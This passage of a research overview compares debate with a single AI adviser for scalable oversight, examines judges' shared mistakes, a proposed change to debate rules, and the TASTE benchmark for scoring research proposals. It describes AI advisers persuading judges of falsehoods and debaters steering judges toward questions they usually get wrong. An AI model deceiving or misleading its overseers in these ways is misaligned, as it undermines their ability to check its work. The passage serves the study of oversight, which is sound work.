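| Rahman and colleagues | About 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 50% | 49% | 58% |

With Rahman's single adviser, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time when the adviser argued for it and 37% of the time when the adviser argued against it. Those figures are close to the 82% and 38% in Recchia's first study. If Rahman's adviser had been right 75% of the time and judges had responded to it the same way, they would have been right about 72% of the time, slightly more often than with debate. On these figures, debate beats the single adviser only if the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time.

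An adviser that argues for a randomly chosen side is a poor stand-in for a system that gives its own best answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any such method had done better than people who simply consulted a modern AI system that chose its own answer. Carro's experiment was not such a test, because the researchers assigned the adviser's side.

However, a judge who copies all of the system's answers scores well while the system is honest but gives it no incentive to stay honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) therefore proposes to measure how much a method favours truth-telling over deception. Debate looks better on a rough version of this measure. Rahman's single adviser convinced the judge 84% of the time when arguing for the truth and 63% of the time when arguing for a falsehood, a difference of 21 points. In debate,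 the truthful side won 70% of the time and the other side 30%, a difference of 40 points. For a developer who trains a system on judges' verdicts, this difference may matter more than the judges' accuracy.

### Mistakes that judges share

Adding judges helps only if their mistakes differ, as with averaging estimates. In Carro's experiment, a vote that combined small groups' separate verdicts and gave more weight to confident judges was 65% accurate. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

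Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time overall. In the first case below, every question is equally hard. In the second, a quarter of the questions are misleading, and each judge has only a 30% chance of getting one of those right, compared with 70% for each of the other questions.

| Judges voting | Majority right, all questions equally hard | Majority right, a quarter of questions misleading |
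|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

With 101 judges, the majority is wrong on almost every misleading question, by a margin that looks decisive. AI judges have the same problem. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best panel of three language models was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single model (89.55%), because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

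*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers AI agents that do safety research and learn from human reviewers. The mistakes that remain in their work after training and selection will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents built from the same model may also repeat each other's mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

One remedy is to choose judges who differ from one another. Carro and colleagues tested this on panels of seven AI judges. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the judges came from different models, but made panels of copies of one model slightly less accurate. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so it isn't clear which kind of difference helped.

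*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes changing the rules of debate instead. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, say 1%, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob first picks up to 1% of all questions. If the debate reaches one of them, he may replace the judge's answer with his own. In theory, Alice can then win only with an argument that would hold up if the judge were wrong on any 1% of questions. Bob can defeat a case that depends on a single answer by overruling that answer, but if three separate answers would each be enough to support her case, he has to overrule all three.

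Bob's allowance may be too generous, because 1% of all questions could easily include every question about one particular program, and then Alice could never show that the program is safe. It may also be too small, because people might be wrong on 1% of the questions they usually meet, but skilled debaters could steer the argument towards strange questions on which people are usually wrong. Nobody can directly measure the judge's error rate on questions without known answers, but giving a sample of them to larger teams with more time would provide a rough estimate.

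### Experts judging research proposals

Some questions, such as how good a research proposal is, have no answer that anyone can look up. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After it, they matched 68% of the time, counting only preferences held with strong confidence. The comparison is with people who were not in the same conversation, so the increase did not come merely from partners persuading each other. Some disagreements had come from misreading a proposal, a random error that a conversation can fix.

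Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. On the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that researchers agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, and they could not clearly distinguish most models' performance from chance. The researchers might also have done better with more time. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal.

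The test measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows how often the experts are right. If they were right on 85% of the pairs, a model that always picked the better proposal would score 85%, and a model that shared all their mistakes would score 100%. So the test is useful for models whose judgement is worse than the experts', but could give a lower score to a model whose judgement is better. To find out whether a model that disagrees with the experts has better or worse judgement, somebody would have to carry out some of the proposals, including ones the experts rejected.
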